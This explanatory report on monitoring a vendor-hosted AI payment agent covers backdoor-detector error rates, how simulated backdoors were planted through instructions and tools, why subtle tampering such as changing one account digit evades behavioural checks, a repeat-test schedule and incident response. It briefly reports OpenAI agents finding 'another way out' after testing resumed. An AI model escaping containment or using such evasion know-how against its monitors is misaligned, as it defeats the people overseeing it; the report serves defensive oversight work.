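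The best detector missed 7.0% of the backdoored traces and flagged 7.1% of the sound ones. (These rates imply an accuracy of about 93%, which doesn't quite match the 90.6% in the table.) With 80 invoices a day, the manufacturer would get about six false alarms. If one run in 100 were bad, only about 12% of alarms would be real. The detector did worse for GPT-5.1, missing 15% of the backdoors and, judging from its reported precision, flagging about 22% of the sound traces.

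A real attack could be much harder to catch. Sanna simulated backdoors by adding malicious examples to the agent's instructions or replacing its tools, and excluded backdoors in a model's weights. The study also included only attacks that noticeably changed at least two of the 51 measurements. Most of the signs were of data theft. In one kind of attack, for example, the agent read an average of 12.3 files instead of 2.1. A payment agent that changes one digit of an account number would read the same files in the same order. An attacker who knew the measurements could also imitate normal values, which Sanna didn't test.

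The manufacturer doesn't see most of these steps because they happen on the vendor's servers. The vendor could run such a detector, and the manufacturer could help train it on recorded runs from the stand-in tests, since the manufacturer already knows which messages in those runs were false. Sanna suggests retraining every three months, or immediately after a major model update.

### A schedule for repeat tests

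Suppose a test runs every T days and catches a given change with probability q. If the change can happen on any day, the average delay before the manufacturer discovers it is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With a monthly test that catches 80% of changes, the average delay in detecting a change is 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 days. A weekly test with the same detection rate reduces it to about five days. Even the weekly test is too slow to stop a theft, so the payment rules have to limit the loss. The schedule below is a starting point, which the manufacturer should tighten if it gives the agent more authority.

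| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every order | The fixed payment rules |
| Every day | Payments by supplier, blocked orders and any use of the bait |
| Every month | The model's identity, 400 practice invoices, and 50 past orders against the developer's records |
| Every three months | New prompt injections, the stand-in tests, all permissions, and a trial of the off switch |
| Every year | The full set of tests from before the purchase, with new invoices |

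Some events call for a test the same day: a vendor's notice of a new model, instruction, tool or router, a reported attack on a component in the inventory, a sudden change in the agent's speed, a rise in blocked orders, or an outage. During an outage, the router may switch to a fallback model and stay on it afterwards. An outage can also expose an intrusion, as at OpenAI, where the crash of the shared store led investigators to the intruders' administrator account.

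### Telling an update from random variation

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the payment agent won't make exactly the same choices every month, even if nobody has changed it. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how much its choices normally vary when the inputs are the same.

A manufacturer can measure how much an agent's choices normally vary by giving it the same 400 practice invoices twice in one week, with the same supplier records and exchange rates. Suppose the agent makes a different choice on 12 of them, or 3%. A month later, the manufacturer runs the invoices again and compares the choices with those from the first run. In a standard comparison of two percentages, 24 or more differences would be a statistically significant increase at the 5% level.

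But a manufacturer that used this threshold every month would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps the yearly risk at about 5% and raises the threshold to 31 differing invoices. If the agent differs on 24 to 30, the manufacturer can repeat the test with other invoices in the next few days, because a difference caused by an update will remain, while one caused by random variation will usually disappear.

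The manufacturer can narrow down the cause by renting the same underlying model directly and sending it the same questions each month. If those answers change at the same time as the agent's choices, the developer has probably updated the model. If they stay the same, the vendor or the router is the more likely cause. The manufacturer can then ask the vendor what changed and on what date, and check whether the agent's daily work changed that day.

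### When a test fails

The first response should limit the harm without assuming that the vendor has cheated, particularly after an identity test, which can raise false alarms.

| Result | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay an unknown account in real work, or somebody uses the bait | Switch the agent off, and call the bank if money has left |
| The identity test fails | Have an employee approve every order, ask for the developer's records, and test again with another method |
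| The agent's choices differ on 31 or more practice invoices | Have an employee approve every order, and repeat the original tests on the new version |
| The choices differ on 24 to 30 | Keep the usual limits and repeat the test with other invoices |

Someone needs the authority to do this at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The manufacturer can use the same limit. It can also have its software automatically withdraw the agent's right to make payments without approval when the agent behaves unexpectedly, as the six agencies recommend.

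The manufacturer should then save the test results, the messages and the version names, and ask the vendor for its logs before anybody deletes them. It also has to recheck the real orders since the last clean test, which would be about 1,700 orders after a month. A program can compare all the accounts and amounts with the purchase orders in minutes, and employees can read a sample of the rest.

Returning to the previous version of the agent helps if an update caused the fault, but not if the fault is a backdoor that the earlier version also contains. Fixing only the fault that was found isn't enough either, as OpenAI learned when its agents found another way out a day after testing resumed. The manufacturer should repeat all the original tests, have the agent only prepare drafts for a few weeks, and then let it make small payments without approval again. If the vendor can't explain what went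 wrong, the agent should continue to only prepare drafts while the manufacturer gets ready to replace it.
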